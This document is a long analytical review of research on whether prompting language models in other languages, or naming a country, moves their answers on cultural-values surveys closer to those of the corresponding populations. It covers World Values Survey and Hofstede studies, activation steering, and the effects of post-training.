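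In two of the situations, either you say "that plate" or the other person says "this plate". The obvious interpretation in both is that the plate near the other person has gone. The table gives the share of answers that fit this interpretation, including incomplete answers that mention only that the plate near you is left. The human figures come from the 80 participants whose questions contained no extra clues such as "my" or "yours".

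| Respondent | You say "that", English | You say "that", Chinese | The other person says "this", English | The other person says "this", Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81.5% | 52.5% | 62.5% | 86% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 38% | 70% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 62% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38% | 20% | 62% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Qwen3 Max | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

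The English speakers had a clearer idea of what "that" refers to, but many failed to take the other person's point of view. The Chinese speakers took the other person's point of view easily but disagreed about *nà*, the usual translation of "that". This difference may come from the meanings of the words rather than culture. Each group answered only in its own language, so the study can't separate these two explanations, unlike the experiments with bilinguals.

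Wang and colleagues conclude that the models show no cultural differences and reason in an English-centred way in both languages. This fits Gemini well, but not Claude. When the other person said "this plate", Claude took that person's perspective in 62% of its English answers and none of its Chinese ones. Most of the Chinese answers treated the plate near Claude's own character as the one that was gone. Claude's answers therefore depended heavily on the language, but Claude was worse at taking another perspective in Chinese, whereas Chinese speakers were better at it than English speakers.

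Many of the models' other answers fit neither perspective. The models often answered that all three plates remained, even though someone had just eaten one. Qwen did so in 54% to 84% of its answers, depending on the situation and language, compared with at most 1% for people. Each model percentage comes from only five questions, asked ten times, so a difference like the one between GPT-5.1's 54% and 38% could easily depend on the choice of scenes.

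### What survives

All four studies are consistent with the claim that switching from English to Chinese can change a particular model's answers to a particular test. The broader claim that Chinese prompts generally make models more interdependent and holistic still depends on results from GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5. Both models are old, and no published study seems to have given the original questions to their successors. The later studies changed both the models and the questions, so they can't show whether the effect disappeared in newer models or was specific to the original questions.

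The shift in attribution seems the most likely of these effects to generalise. Lu and colleagues found that both of their models put more weight on circumstances when prompted in Chinese. Hu and colleagues found a related shift in ERNIE 4.5, although the Chinese name in their scenario could have caused it. Sun and Wang's attribution experiment is only weak evidence against this effect because of its persona and scoring. The shift in social orientation has less independent support, because the later studies did not repeat the collectivism scales and only ERNIE's choice of circles changed again.

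None of this shows that a model prompted in Chinese answers like a Chinese respondent. Only the study of "this" and "that" collected answers from Chinese speakers to the same questions it gave the models, and no model reproduced the difference between the two groups of speakers. For the cultural measures, researchers could repeat the experiment by Ji and colleagues with both people and models. They would use the same triads in both languages, keep names and places constant, and test each language with a Chinese persona, an American persona and no persona. They would also need to report each model separately, because opposite shifts like those of GPT-4o and ERNIE can cancel out in an average.

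## Does prompting in a country's language bring answers closer to its people?

Most of the experiments with Chinese prompts tested whether a model's answers changed with the language, not whether they moved towards the answers of the people who speak it. Researchers can test the second question for many languages at once with data from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire.

### When a shift improves the fit

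Let g be the gap between a population's average answers and the model's answers to English prompts, with one number for each question. Let s be the shift in the model's answers when the prompt changes to the population's language. The remaining gap is g − s, and its squared length is

|g − s|² = |g|² − 2(s·g) + |s|²

The dot product s·g is the sum, over all questions, of the shift on each question times the gap on that question. The fit improves only if 2(s·g) is greater than |s|².

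Suppose there are two questions and g = (1.0, −0.5). The population's average is one point above the model's answer to the first question and half a point below its answer to the second, so the squared distance is 1.0² + 0.5² = 1.25. Here is what two different shifts would do:

| Shift s | 2(s·g) | Squared length of s | New squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.17 |
| (−0.1, 0.6) | −0.80 | 0.37 | 2.42 |

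The first shift improves the fit slightly, even though the second answer moves the wrong way. The second shift nearly doubles the squared distance. *Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a Princeton thesis, placed eight models on the cultural map and found a similar complication in real data. Naming a country often reduced a model's distance from it, but distance and direction did not always improve together.

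If a shift is unrelated to the gap, s·g is zero on average and the squared distance grows by |s|². A model that merely answers more erratically in Turkish will therefore seem to move away from Turkish people. An overshoot can also count as an improvement. If the gap on a single question is 1.0 and the answer shifts by 1.8 in the right direction, the distance falls to 0.8, although the answer is now almost as far off in the other direction.

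### Ten models in eleven languages

Early studies disagreed about whether prompting in a country's language helps. According to the literature review in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2023) had three older language models fill in a missing word in survey statements in 13 languages. The answers differed between languages, but these differences did not match those between countries in the surveys. Cao and colleagues (2023) gave Hofstede's questionnaire to an early version of ChatGPT and found that prompting in the local language generally brought its answers closer to those of the country's people.

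*LLMs and Cultural Values*, by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (*Computational Linguistics*, July 2026), is a much larger study. They asked ten models 24 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and 39 from the World Values Survey, in 11 languages. They used four kinds of prompts and ran each 12 times, which produced 332,640 answers. They paired each language with one country, or with the Arab countries as a group where Hofstede's data combine them. First-language speakers checked the translations.

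After excluding the prompts that specified no perspective, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn compared the other three kinds with human data in two ways. One was to take a single question and check whether the model's answers varied across countries as people's did. The other was to take a single country and check whether the model gave high and low answers to the same questions as its people. These are the average correlations:

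| Prompt | One Hofstede dimension, across countries | One World Values Survey question, across countries | One country, across World Values Survey questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, answering as "a human" | .10 | .23 | .47 |
| Local language, answering as a person from the country | .28 | .38 | .57 |
| English, answering as a person from the country | .53 | .44 | .55 |

A country cue helped more than prompting in the country's language. Combining the two matched a country's overall pattern about as well as an English prompt with a country cue, but was worse at telling countries apart.

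The models did respond to the prompt's language. On the World Values Survey questions, changing only the language made their answers vary almost as much across countries as changing only the country cue did (coefficients of variation of .16 and .18). Language had a weak effect because its shifts, though similar in size, moved answers less towards those of the people in question.

Of Hofstede's dimensions, models did best on individualism. The average correlation was .36 with language alone, .59 with language and a country cue, and .78 with a country cue in English. With language alone, correlations for individual models ranged from .79 for GPT-4o to −.31 for Mistral Large. Hofstede's country scores are widely published, so a model asked to answer as a Dutch person may be drawing on descriptions of the Dutch as individualists. That would explain why the cue works so well here without requiring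 any deeper knowledge of Dutch values.

### How much does language do by itself?

The English prompts that asked for the answer of "a human" provide a baseline. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn published the correlations between every prompt and every population, so we can compare this baseline with the prompts aimed at each country. The table covers the ten countries other than the United States:

| Population | English, no country | Own language, no country | English with country cue | Own language with country cue |
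|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | .09 | .26 | .48 | .41 |
| Brazil | .35 | .36 | .40 | .44 |
| China | .24 | .38 | .43 | .53 |
| Germany | .81 | .76 | .85 | .80 |
| India | −.03 | .25 | .20 | .33 |
| Iran | .15 | .30 | .42 | .40 |
| Japan | .69 | .74 | .74 | .80 |
| Netherlands | .81 | .84 | .92 | .88 |
| Russia | .30 | .23 | .46 | .39 |
| Turkey | .08 | .28 | .32 | .43 |
| Average | .35 | .44 | .52 | .54 |

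Switching to the local language improved the match for eight of the ten populations, with an average gain of .09 across all ten. A country cue in English improved it by .17 on average, and the two together by .19. Although the last two averages are close, results varied by country, and the combination was best for China, India, Japan, Turkey and Brazil. Each correlation uses at most 23 questions, and the paper reports no significance tests, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

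Some of the benefit of prompting in a country's language may not be specific to that country's people. When prompts had no country cue, Iranians' answers correlated at .30 with the models' answers to Farsi prompts, but at .36 with answers to Arabic prompts and .37 with answers to Hindi prompts. Turkish people's answers also correlated more strongly with answers to Arabic prompts (.33) than with answers to Turkish prompts (.28). If Farsi prompts drew out specifically Iranian values, the answers to them should have matched Iranians' answers best. The models may instead give somewhat more traditional answers in several languages, which would bring them closer to several traditional societies.

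When asked how important religion is, the models gave answers closer to Egyptians' in Arabic than in English, but their answers in Russian were further from Russians'. On a scale from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important), the models averaged 2.79 in English and 1.89 in Arabic, which closed about half the gap to the Egyptian average of 1.03. An English prompt asking for an Arab person's answer closed nearly all of it, with an average of 1.08. In Russian, the models averaged 3.13, while Russians averaged 2.46. DeepSeek even rated religion as less important in Arabic (3.50) than in Chinese (3.00).

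### The pull towards four countries

Whatever the prompt, the models' answers were usually closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. When prompts in Chinese didn't specify a country, the answers correlated at .81 with Germans' answers and only .38 with Chinese people's. When prompts in Turkish asked for a Turkish person's answer, the models' answers still correlated more strongly with Americans' (.66) than with Turks' (.43).

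The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen showed the same pull as the American ones. Japanese people's own answers to these questions are similar to those of the other three populations in this group.

The choice of questions probably strengthened the pattern. Ten of the 23 questions ask whether something is justifiable, including divorce, abortion, casual sex and homosexuality. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn chose these ten because countries disagree about them so much. The models were more permissive than people on most of them, rating homosexuality at 8.71 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.64 for the human populations. Part of the pull towards the four countries may therefore reflect social tolerance rather than all the ways the Netherlands differs from Turkey.

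Only the Arab cue clearly weakened this pull. In English, it lowered the correlation with the Dutch to .17. But the resulting answers matched Iranians (.67) and Turks (.62) better than Egyptians (.48), so the models had moved towards a broader region, not specifically towards Egypt. (Egypt's survey also omitted four of the questions about sex, so its correlation uses fewer questions.)

### Role-play or forecast?

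Different ways of mentioning a country in a prompt have different effects. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared three of them in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They tested four models in seven languages and 13 language-country pairs, such as Arabic in Jordan and Spanish in Mexico.

Their measure corresponds to the condition above. It is the distance between the model's English answer and the human answers, minus the distance after changing the prompt. All the changed prompts were in the local language. The largest possible distance is 1, and positive numbers mean the model's answers moved closer to people's.

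| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country | −0.005 | −0.010 | +0.012 | −0.034 |
| User is from the country | +0.007 | +0.018 | +0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as if from the country | +0.031 | +0.019 | +0.059 | +0.020 |
| Predict how someone from the country would answer | +0.073 | +0.019 | +0.075 | +0.034 |

Changing only the language moved the answers by 0.105 to 0.137, depending on the model, but only Gemini's answers moved closer to people's, and only slightly. Forecasting worked better than role-play for every model except Claude, where the two did equally well. For GPT-5.4, forecasting reduced the distance from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth.

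The distance measure may favour forecasts. Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer from the model with the whole distribution of human answers, and for questions with ordered options, the median has the smallest distance. A request to predict someone's answer invites a typical response, while a request to play a person lets the model choose an untypical one. A single answer also can't match a divided country. If half the population chooses 1 on a five-point scale and the other half chooses 5, every possible answer has a distance of 0.5.

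Like the estimates of everyday norms, a good forecast shows that a model has accurate information about a population, but it doesn't show how the model itself answers.

The forecasts helped most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and least for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, where they made Qwen's fit worse. This can happen because g in the formula is small when a model's English answers are already close to British ones, so even a moderate shift can overshoot. Wedgwood and colleagues also found that the models did well on religion but poorly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for example, overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese people report.

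The country prompts were all in the local language, so this study can't show whether English prompts would have worked as well. It also has only one answer for each combination of model, prompt, question and language-country pair, so it can't separate the effect of a prompt from random variation between runs.

### A study in which language helped

The strongest evidence for prompting in the local language comes from *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026). The researchers tested eight models on 144 World Values Survey questions in eight languages, covering ten countries. The models estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option, rather than choosing one themselves. A score of 1 means the estimates match the survey exactly.

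The researchers compared English and local-language prompts under three conditions: with no country, with an instruction to pretend to be from the country, and with that instruction plus five examples of real survey results from the country. The local language gave better scores in more than 82% of the 240 combinations of model, country and condition. These are the averages across models for China and Germany:

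| Condition | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country | .812 | .837 | .841 | .861 |
| Country persona | .836 | .859 | .861 | .877 |
| Country persona with examples | .860 | .877 | .858 | .890 |

For both countries, switching the language without naming a country helped as much as naming the country in English. Switching the language also added about .02 to the persona's effect, which seems to contradict the finding that combining the two brings no gain.

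The results for individual models partly resolve this. For GPT-5, prompting the Chinese persona in Chinese instead of English raised the score only from .895 to .898, and prompting the German persona in German left it at .913. For DeepSeek-R1, the same changes raised the scores by .020 and .017. So whether a model benefits from combining persona and language depends on how well it already responds to the country's name in English.

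The task is different too. When a model has to estimate percentages for an unnamed country, a question in Chinese may suggest that the country is China. Asking the model to pick one answer does less to suggest a population. This could explain why language alone helped here but hardly did in the study by Wedgwood and colleagues. Durmus and colleagues (2023) found no improvement from translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish in an earlier study that used the probabilities of a Claude model's answers, as Liu and colleagues note.

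The table compares Chinese prompts with Chinese people and German prompts with Germans, but not Chinese prompts with Germans or German prompts with Chinese people. If models spread their percentages more evenly in any language other than English, their scores could rise for many countries at once. Comparing each language with every population, as Bulté and Rigouts Terryn did, would make the result more convincing by showing whether Chinese prompts match Chinese people in particular.

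Other studies of combined prompts also give mixed results. In the first paper by Luther and Brown, country cues in English reduced the models' total distance from the United States and China by 18.7%, compared with 4.9% for cues in Chinese. In their second paper, cues helped seven of the eight models, but the United States remained the best match overall. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, the effect depended on the questionnaire. On a test of moral values, a persona worked better if it matched the model's country of origin, but on World Values Survey questions, it worked better if it came from the other country. The prompt's language can also affect models differently, and it had opposite effects on Claude's and Gemini's advice on personal dilemmas.

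### One language, many countries

A prompt in Spanish could come from Mexico, Argentina or Spain. Without a country cue, the model has to give users in all three the same answer. If the average answers in two countries that share a language are two points apart, any single answer will be at least one point away from one of them. Better training data in that language wouldn't remove this limit.

Researchers have differed in whom they compare a model's answers with. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn compared answers to English prompts with the United States alone and, for the World Values Survey questions, answers to Arabic prompts with Egypt. When a prompt named no country, Wedgwood and colleagues compared the answers with those of everyone who had taken the survey in the prompt's language. When it named a country, they used only the people in that country who had taken the survey in that language.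 Their Canadian data therefore come from Canadians interviewed in French, although the prompt named only Canada. Similarly, Kenyans who choose an English interview may differ from other Kenyans.

Comparing countries that share a language also tests a country cue separately from language. That study used English prompts for Kenya, Great Britain and the United States, so only the cue could change the answers. The forecasts worked well for Kenya but poorly for the other two. However, naming the country isn't always enough. When Eriksson and colleagues used prompts that differed only in naming Algeria or Saudi Arabia, no model recovered the difference between the two countries' everyday norms.

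Prompting in a language closely tied to one country doesn't guarantee answers that match those of its people. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale compared models' answers with survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and concluded that a model that can use a language does not necessarily represent the values of its speakers.

Translating a survey question can also change its meaning. The survey's English version asks about "having casual sex". Bulté and Rigouts Terryn translate the German version back as sex "with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships" and the Arabic one as sex outside marriage. A model might give a stricter answer in Arabic because of this difference. Its answer could then be closer to that of Arabic speakers, who answered the same Arabic version, without any change in its values.

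### When a country cue produces a stereotype

Country cues work better on average than prompting in the country's language, but they can also make a model produce caricatures. When Gemini answered as a Dutch person, it once described its ideal job as leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama began several of its answers as a Russian with "Comrade".

Stereotypes can also affect the results. Only 25% of Japanese people named hard work among the most important qualities for children to learn, the lowest share in any of the 11 populations. The models included it in 51% of their answers to Japanese prompts without a country cue, 72% with the cue, and 73% when the prompt was in English with the cue. On this question, the cue moved the answers further from those of Japanese people and closer to a popular image of Japan as hardworking.

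Answers can move closer to a country's average and still stereotype its people, because the measured fit can improve even when a shift in the right direction goes too far. When prompted in English with no country named, the models rated the importance of religion at 2.79, where lower numbers mean more important. The Indian average was 1.56, and an English prompt asking for an Indian person's answer produced 1.27. This is much closer, but it makes Indians seem more religious than they reported being. To detect such exaggeration, researchers would have to publish the direction of the remaining error for each question along with the overall distance.

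## What inside the model produces the default profile, and what does language change?

Prompting a model in a country's language changes its answers, but naming the country brings them closer to the answers of people there more reliably. Questionnaires alone can't explain why, because they record only the model's answers. Researchers have therefore started to examine and alter the calculations inside models, and to compare the same model before and after post-training.

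### Three depths of a language effect

Language might affect only how a model reads the wording and uses the answer scale. For example, a model could agree more readily in Chinese, or choose the second of two options more often in Russian. The same shift would then appear on questions unrelated to culture, and would change direction when a researcher reversed the scale or swapped the options.

A deeper effect of language would be consistent across tasks. If Chinese prompts made a model more interdependent, its ratings, self-descriptions and advice on family dilemmas should all shift in that direction, and the shift should persist with new questions and careful translation.

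The deepest effect language could have is to change the internal representations that produce the model's answers. To show this, a researcher would have to find a pattern inside the model that represents a value such as independence, show that the pattern differs between languages, and show that removing this difference removes the difference in answers. Different internal activity alone is not enough evidence, since Chinese and English prompts always produce some difference, if only because the model has to reply in the right language.

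### Small shifts in Russian

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on 224 short dilemmas, each offering two acceptable actions. In some, one action is more secular than the other. In others, one is more "emancipative" (favouring autonomy, choice, equality and having a say) and the other more obedient. A model's score is the share of dilemmas in which it chooses the more secular or emancipative action. Eleven of the models, many of them Russian, also answered the dilemmas in Russian translation.

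Switching to Russian changed a model's score by an average of 0.029 on the emancipative dilemmas and 0.036 on the secular ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models also ranked in roughly the same order (rank correlations of .90 and .79). Scores varied much more with the model's role in the dilemma, averaging 0.57 when the model acted on a user's behalf and 0.80 when it judged someone else's behaviour, although the dilemmas differed between roles.

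Ten of the eleven models gave more emancipative answers when prompted in Russian. Russia has long been on the survival side of the cultural map, so we would expect the opposite shift if Russian prompts brought out the views of Russian respondents. No single model's shift was significant after correction for multiple tests.

Didenko and colleagues always presented the options in the same order, which could explain the common direction. A word-based check could identify the secular or emancipative action in 141 dilemmas, and that action was the second option in 129 of them. A slightly stronger tendency to choose the second option in Russian would therefore look like a change in values. The researchers found no substantial order effect in a pilot but kept no record of its size.

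They also mention an earlier study in which they used questions modelled on Hofstede's dimensions. In that study, changing the language often made more difference than changing the model. The size of a language effect evidently depends on the questions.

### Shared meanings, language-specific words

A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, each of which updates the model's internal representation of every word, a long list of numbers. Wendler and colleagues (2024) checked which word Llama 2 would produce if processing stopped at a given layer. When the model translated between two languages other than English, the English word was often the most probable one in the middle layers, before the word in the target language became more probable. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that many of the same internal features were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it gave the opposite of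 "small" in English, French and Chinese. Hu and colleagues cite both studies as evidence against the idea that each language activates a separate cultural mind.

Later work has found parts of models that are specific to a language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons (individual units within a layer) that move representations between a shared space of meanings and spaces for particular languages. According to *Language Arithmetics* (2025), the language-specific neurons in three multilingual models are mostly in the later layers, where a model selects the words it will output.

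In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) used Wikipedia articles in six languages to find neurons that respond mainly to one language. They then used proverbs, poems, social norms, survey statements and other material to find neurons that respond mainly to one culture. On average, 57% of the culture neurons were not among the language neurons. Switching off a culture's neurons made the models worse at predicting text from that culture but had little effect on their predictions for the other five.

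This shows that models have specialised parts for some of this material, but "culture" may be too strong a word for what they represent. A neuron that responds to German proverbs and poems but not to German Wikipedia could be tracking literary or informal style. Predicting text is also different from holding a value, and the study did not test whether switching off these neurons changes survey answers.

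*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compares language with country cues more directly. It uses activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. Writing the prompt in a culture's language and naming the culture both made answers more specific to that culture. The two effects rose and fell at the same layers, but the effect of language was weaker. These results fit the idea that a Chinese prompt acts as an unstated country cue, and would explain why naming the country usually works better.

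### Steering a model's values

Activation steering changes a model's answers without retraining it. Researchers run the model on pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as the same dilemma followed by a traditional or a secular choice. They average the differences between the internal representations of the two versions, which gives a direction, v. While the model answers a new question, they add a multiple of this direction to its representation h at selected layers:

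h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the answers towards one side, and a negative α pushes them towards the other.

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, applied this to the two axes of the cultural map. They turned its ten questions into 600 dilemmas about family, work and law. For instance, the question about how important religion is became a dilemma about whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They used half of the dilemmas to find the directions and the other half to test them.

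They did not have the models write out an answer. They took the scores that the model gives the letters A and B just before it produces a word, and calculated

P = e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋))

where z₊ is the score of the letter for the secular or self-expressive option and z₋ is the score of the other letter. If the scores are 2 and 1, P is 0.73. This method avoids refusals, and random assignment of the letters kept a preference for A or B from looking like a value.

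The three models were small, open versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. All three gave more secular and self-expressive answers to the dilemmas than to direct survey questions, so evasive answers to questionnaires do not fully explain their default lean. Gemini wrote the dilemmas and might have made the secular option sound more reasonable, but two people and a Claude model checked the 300 test dilemmas for neutrality, among other things, and passed 296 by majority vote.

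Dang and colleagues tried to move models' answers towards survey results from Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. Steering worked best at a few layers near the middle of each model. Combining it with a detailed description of a person from the country brought the answers closer to the survey results, on average, than either method alone. Gemma's answers shifted easily, while Llama's hardly changed. Steering also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, from 61% to 53% in the worst case.

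The two axes were hard to separate. Pushing a model along one axis also moved it along the other, by 0.72 to 0.81 units for every unit in the intended direction. Dang and colleagues note that the axes are also correlated among countries (r = .47). But that correlation predicts a shift of only about half a standard deviation on one axis for each standard deviation on the other, so the axes may be more tightly linked in the models than among countries. This comparison is rough because the units on the two axes may not be comparable. A model might represent a single dimension, something like "progressive or conservative", rather than two separate ones.

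These experiments show that the models contain directions that can change their answers about values. The dilemmas were in English, so the experiments don't show that a Vietnamese prompt moves a model along those directions.

Didenko and colleagues also altered the representations of four open models and reversed between 50% and 100% of their choices. Their evidence is weaker because the secular or emancipative action was nearly always the second option, so the direction they found may partly represent a preference for the second option. Consistent with this explanation, the intervention already had its full effect at or near the first layer in three of the four models, before the model had done much processing of the dilemma.

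### One representation, different answers

A model's answers can differ between languages even if it represents a value the same way in all of them. Suppose the probability of an independent choice is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the model's position on a single internal scale of independence. If an English prompt puts the model at 1 and its Chinese translation puts it at 0.5, the probabilities are 73% and 62%. A shared representation also doesn't make a model culturally neutral. If the shared associations come mostly from English text, the model could give Western answers in every language.

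Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, provide an example. They tested four models on dilemmas about twelve "Chinese Social Values", including harmony, patriotism, equality and integrity, which match the core socialist values that the Chinese government promotes. A higher score means stronger agreement with the action that upholds the value:

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
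|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

None of the models scored highest in Chinese. Mistral scored far lower in Chinese than in any other language shown, perhaps because it was trained mainly on English and understood the Chinese dilemmas less well. Yet steering directions that Xu and colleagues derived from Chinese text also worked in the five other languages they tested, so the models seem to use a shared representation across languages but start from different positions on it depending on the language.

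What they share may not be specifically Chinese. In each dilemma, the alternative is to put personal or short-term gain above the value, so the direction could simply separate decent from selfish behaviour.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports even less uniformity in models' responses to moral dilemmas. The moral values that predicted a model's judgments varied with the language, and the patterns only partly matched those of the people who speak it. A model can therefore process meaning in a shared way across languages and still give different answers, but the differences are not necessarily those a cultural psychologist would predict.

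### What post-training changes

Researchers can test whether the default profile comes from the training text or from post-training by comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with its post-trained version. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed Llama 3.1 70B through the post-training that turns it into Tulu 3. At each stage, the model answered six World Values Survey questions while playing the role of real respondents from twelve countries, based on descriptions of about 60 words that covered age, sex, religion and general outlook.

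Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of real people's answers. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do.

| Stage | Exact matches | Spread, WEIRD countries | Spread, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example answers | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
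| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Training on example answers removed about half of the overall spread and hardly improved accuracy. It also opened a gap between the five WEIRD countries and the other seven. Afterwards, the simulated Nigerians, Indonesians and others resembled their compatriots too closely. In an extreme case, GPT-4o's answers on whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife did not vary within any country. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10.

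The base model's wide spread may partly reflect random answers, which would increase the spread everywhere and could hide a gap that already existed. Its average error was larger (1.12 points, compared with 0.93 after the first stage), and it needed a different prompt format because it isn't a chatbot. The gap is not inevitable after post-training, since it was at most 0.08 in a smaller Qwen model post-trained by its developer.

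This is still the most direct measurement of how post-training affects cultural variation. It supports Hu and colleagues' suggestion, based on finished models alone, that post-training reduces this variation. But it measures how well a model imitates other people, not whom the model resembles by default.

Research on political bias, a related field, provides evidence about a model's own answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Rozado in which most chatbots leaned left on political tests, while their base versions were comparatively neutral. This suggests that post-training creates the lean, but the base models may have scored near the centre only because they picked answers haphazardly.

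Post-training doesn't push every model the same way. In the dilemmas that Borah and colleagues used, it made some models more permissive about local norms and others stricter. The effect depends on what the developer rewards. No published study seems to have placed both the base and finished versions of one model on the cultural map, which would show how much of the lean towards self-expression exists before post-training.

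### Causes in the training text

Explanations based on the training text are plausible but mostly untested. The best known is that English dominates that text. Testing this explanation would require training otherwise identical models on different mixes of languages and then measuring their default profiles. Comparing existing models can't replace this experiment because they differ in many other ways. Culturally matched text benefits models that process images, but the benefit concerns knowledge rather than values.

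Overlapping training data may also help explain why Chinese and American models often get similar scores. Developers in different countries often draw on the same collections of web pages, and some web text in smaller languages is translated from English. No one has measured how this overlap affects cultural profiles.

Portugal's national model, AMALIA, shows how material can pass from one model to another. Pita (2026) reports in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* that AMALIA's developers started from a European model, EuroLLM-9B, and trained it further on a mixture that included 5.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Portuguese web text. The Portuguese examples they used for post-training came largely from Gemma 3, an American model. Only 200 language instructions and 156 entries about AMALIA itself were written by hand. So a model can be Portuguese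 in language and ownership but learn how an assistant should behave mainly from an American model.

### Do national models have national profiles?

Pita's own experiment tests whether AMALIA can recognise moral views about authority in 748 Reddit comments translated into Portuguese, not what values AMALIA holds. AMALIA agreed with human coders nearly as well as much larger models did, with an F1 score of 0.71 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.75 for GPT-OSS-120B. When Pita split the definition of "authority" into separate yes-or-no questions and combined the answers by a fixed rule, AMALIA's score fell to 0.36, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell only to 0.73. AMALIA seems to have relied partly on cues such as moral outrage or the mere mention of a powerful person.

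AMALIA scored lower with English instructions, at 0.65 for the full definition and 0.19 for the separate questions. The drop between the two methods was larger than in Portuguese, but not significantly so in Pita's preplanned test. Even a significant difference would have shown only that AMALIA follows instructions better in Portuguese. It would not be evidence about how individualist AMALIA's answers are or what views on family they express.

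Other tests give little reason to expect a model to have its home country's profile. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) compares models in six national settings and reports cases where a homegrown model was much less accurate about its own country than foreign models were.

In Didenko and colleagues' English results, the Russian models do not form a separate group. They chose the second option, usually the secular or emancipative action, in 58% to 73% of cases. American models ranged from 55% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro to 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models whose answers changed most between English and Russian came from both Russian and Chinese developers.

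AMALIA could still provide an unusually good test of how training text affects a model's answers, because researchers know it was built from EuroLLM-9B. They could give both models the same dilemmas in Portuguese and English, and give those dilemmas to a sample of Portuguese people for comparison. They would also need the version of AMALIA from before post-training to separate the effect of the Portuguese web text from that of the examples written by Gemma.
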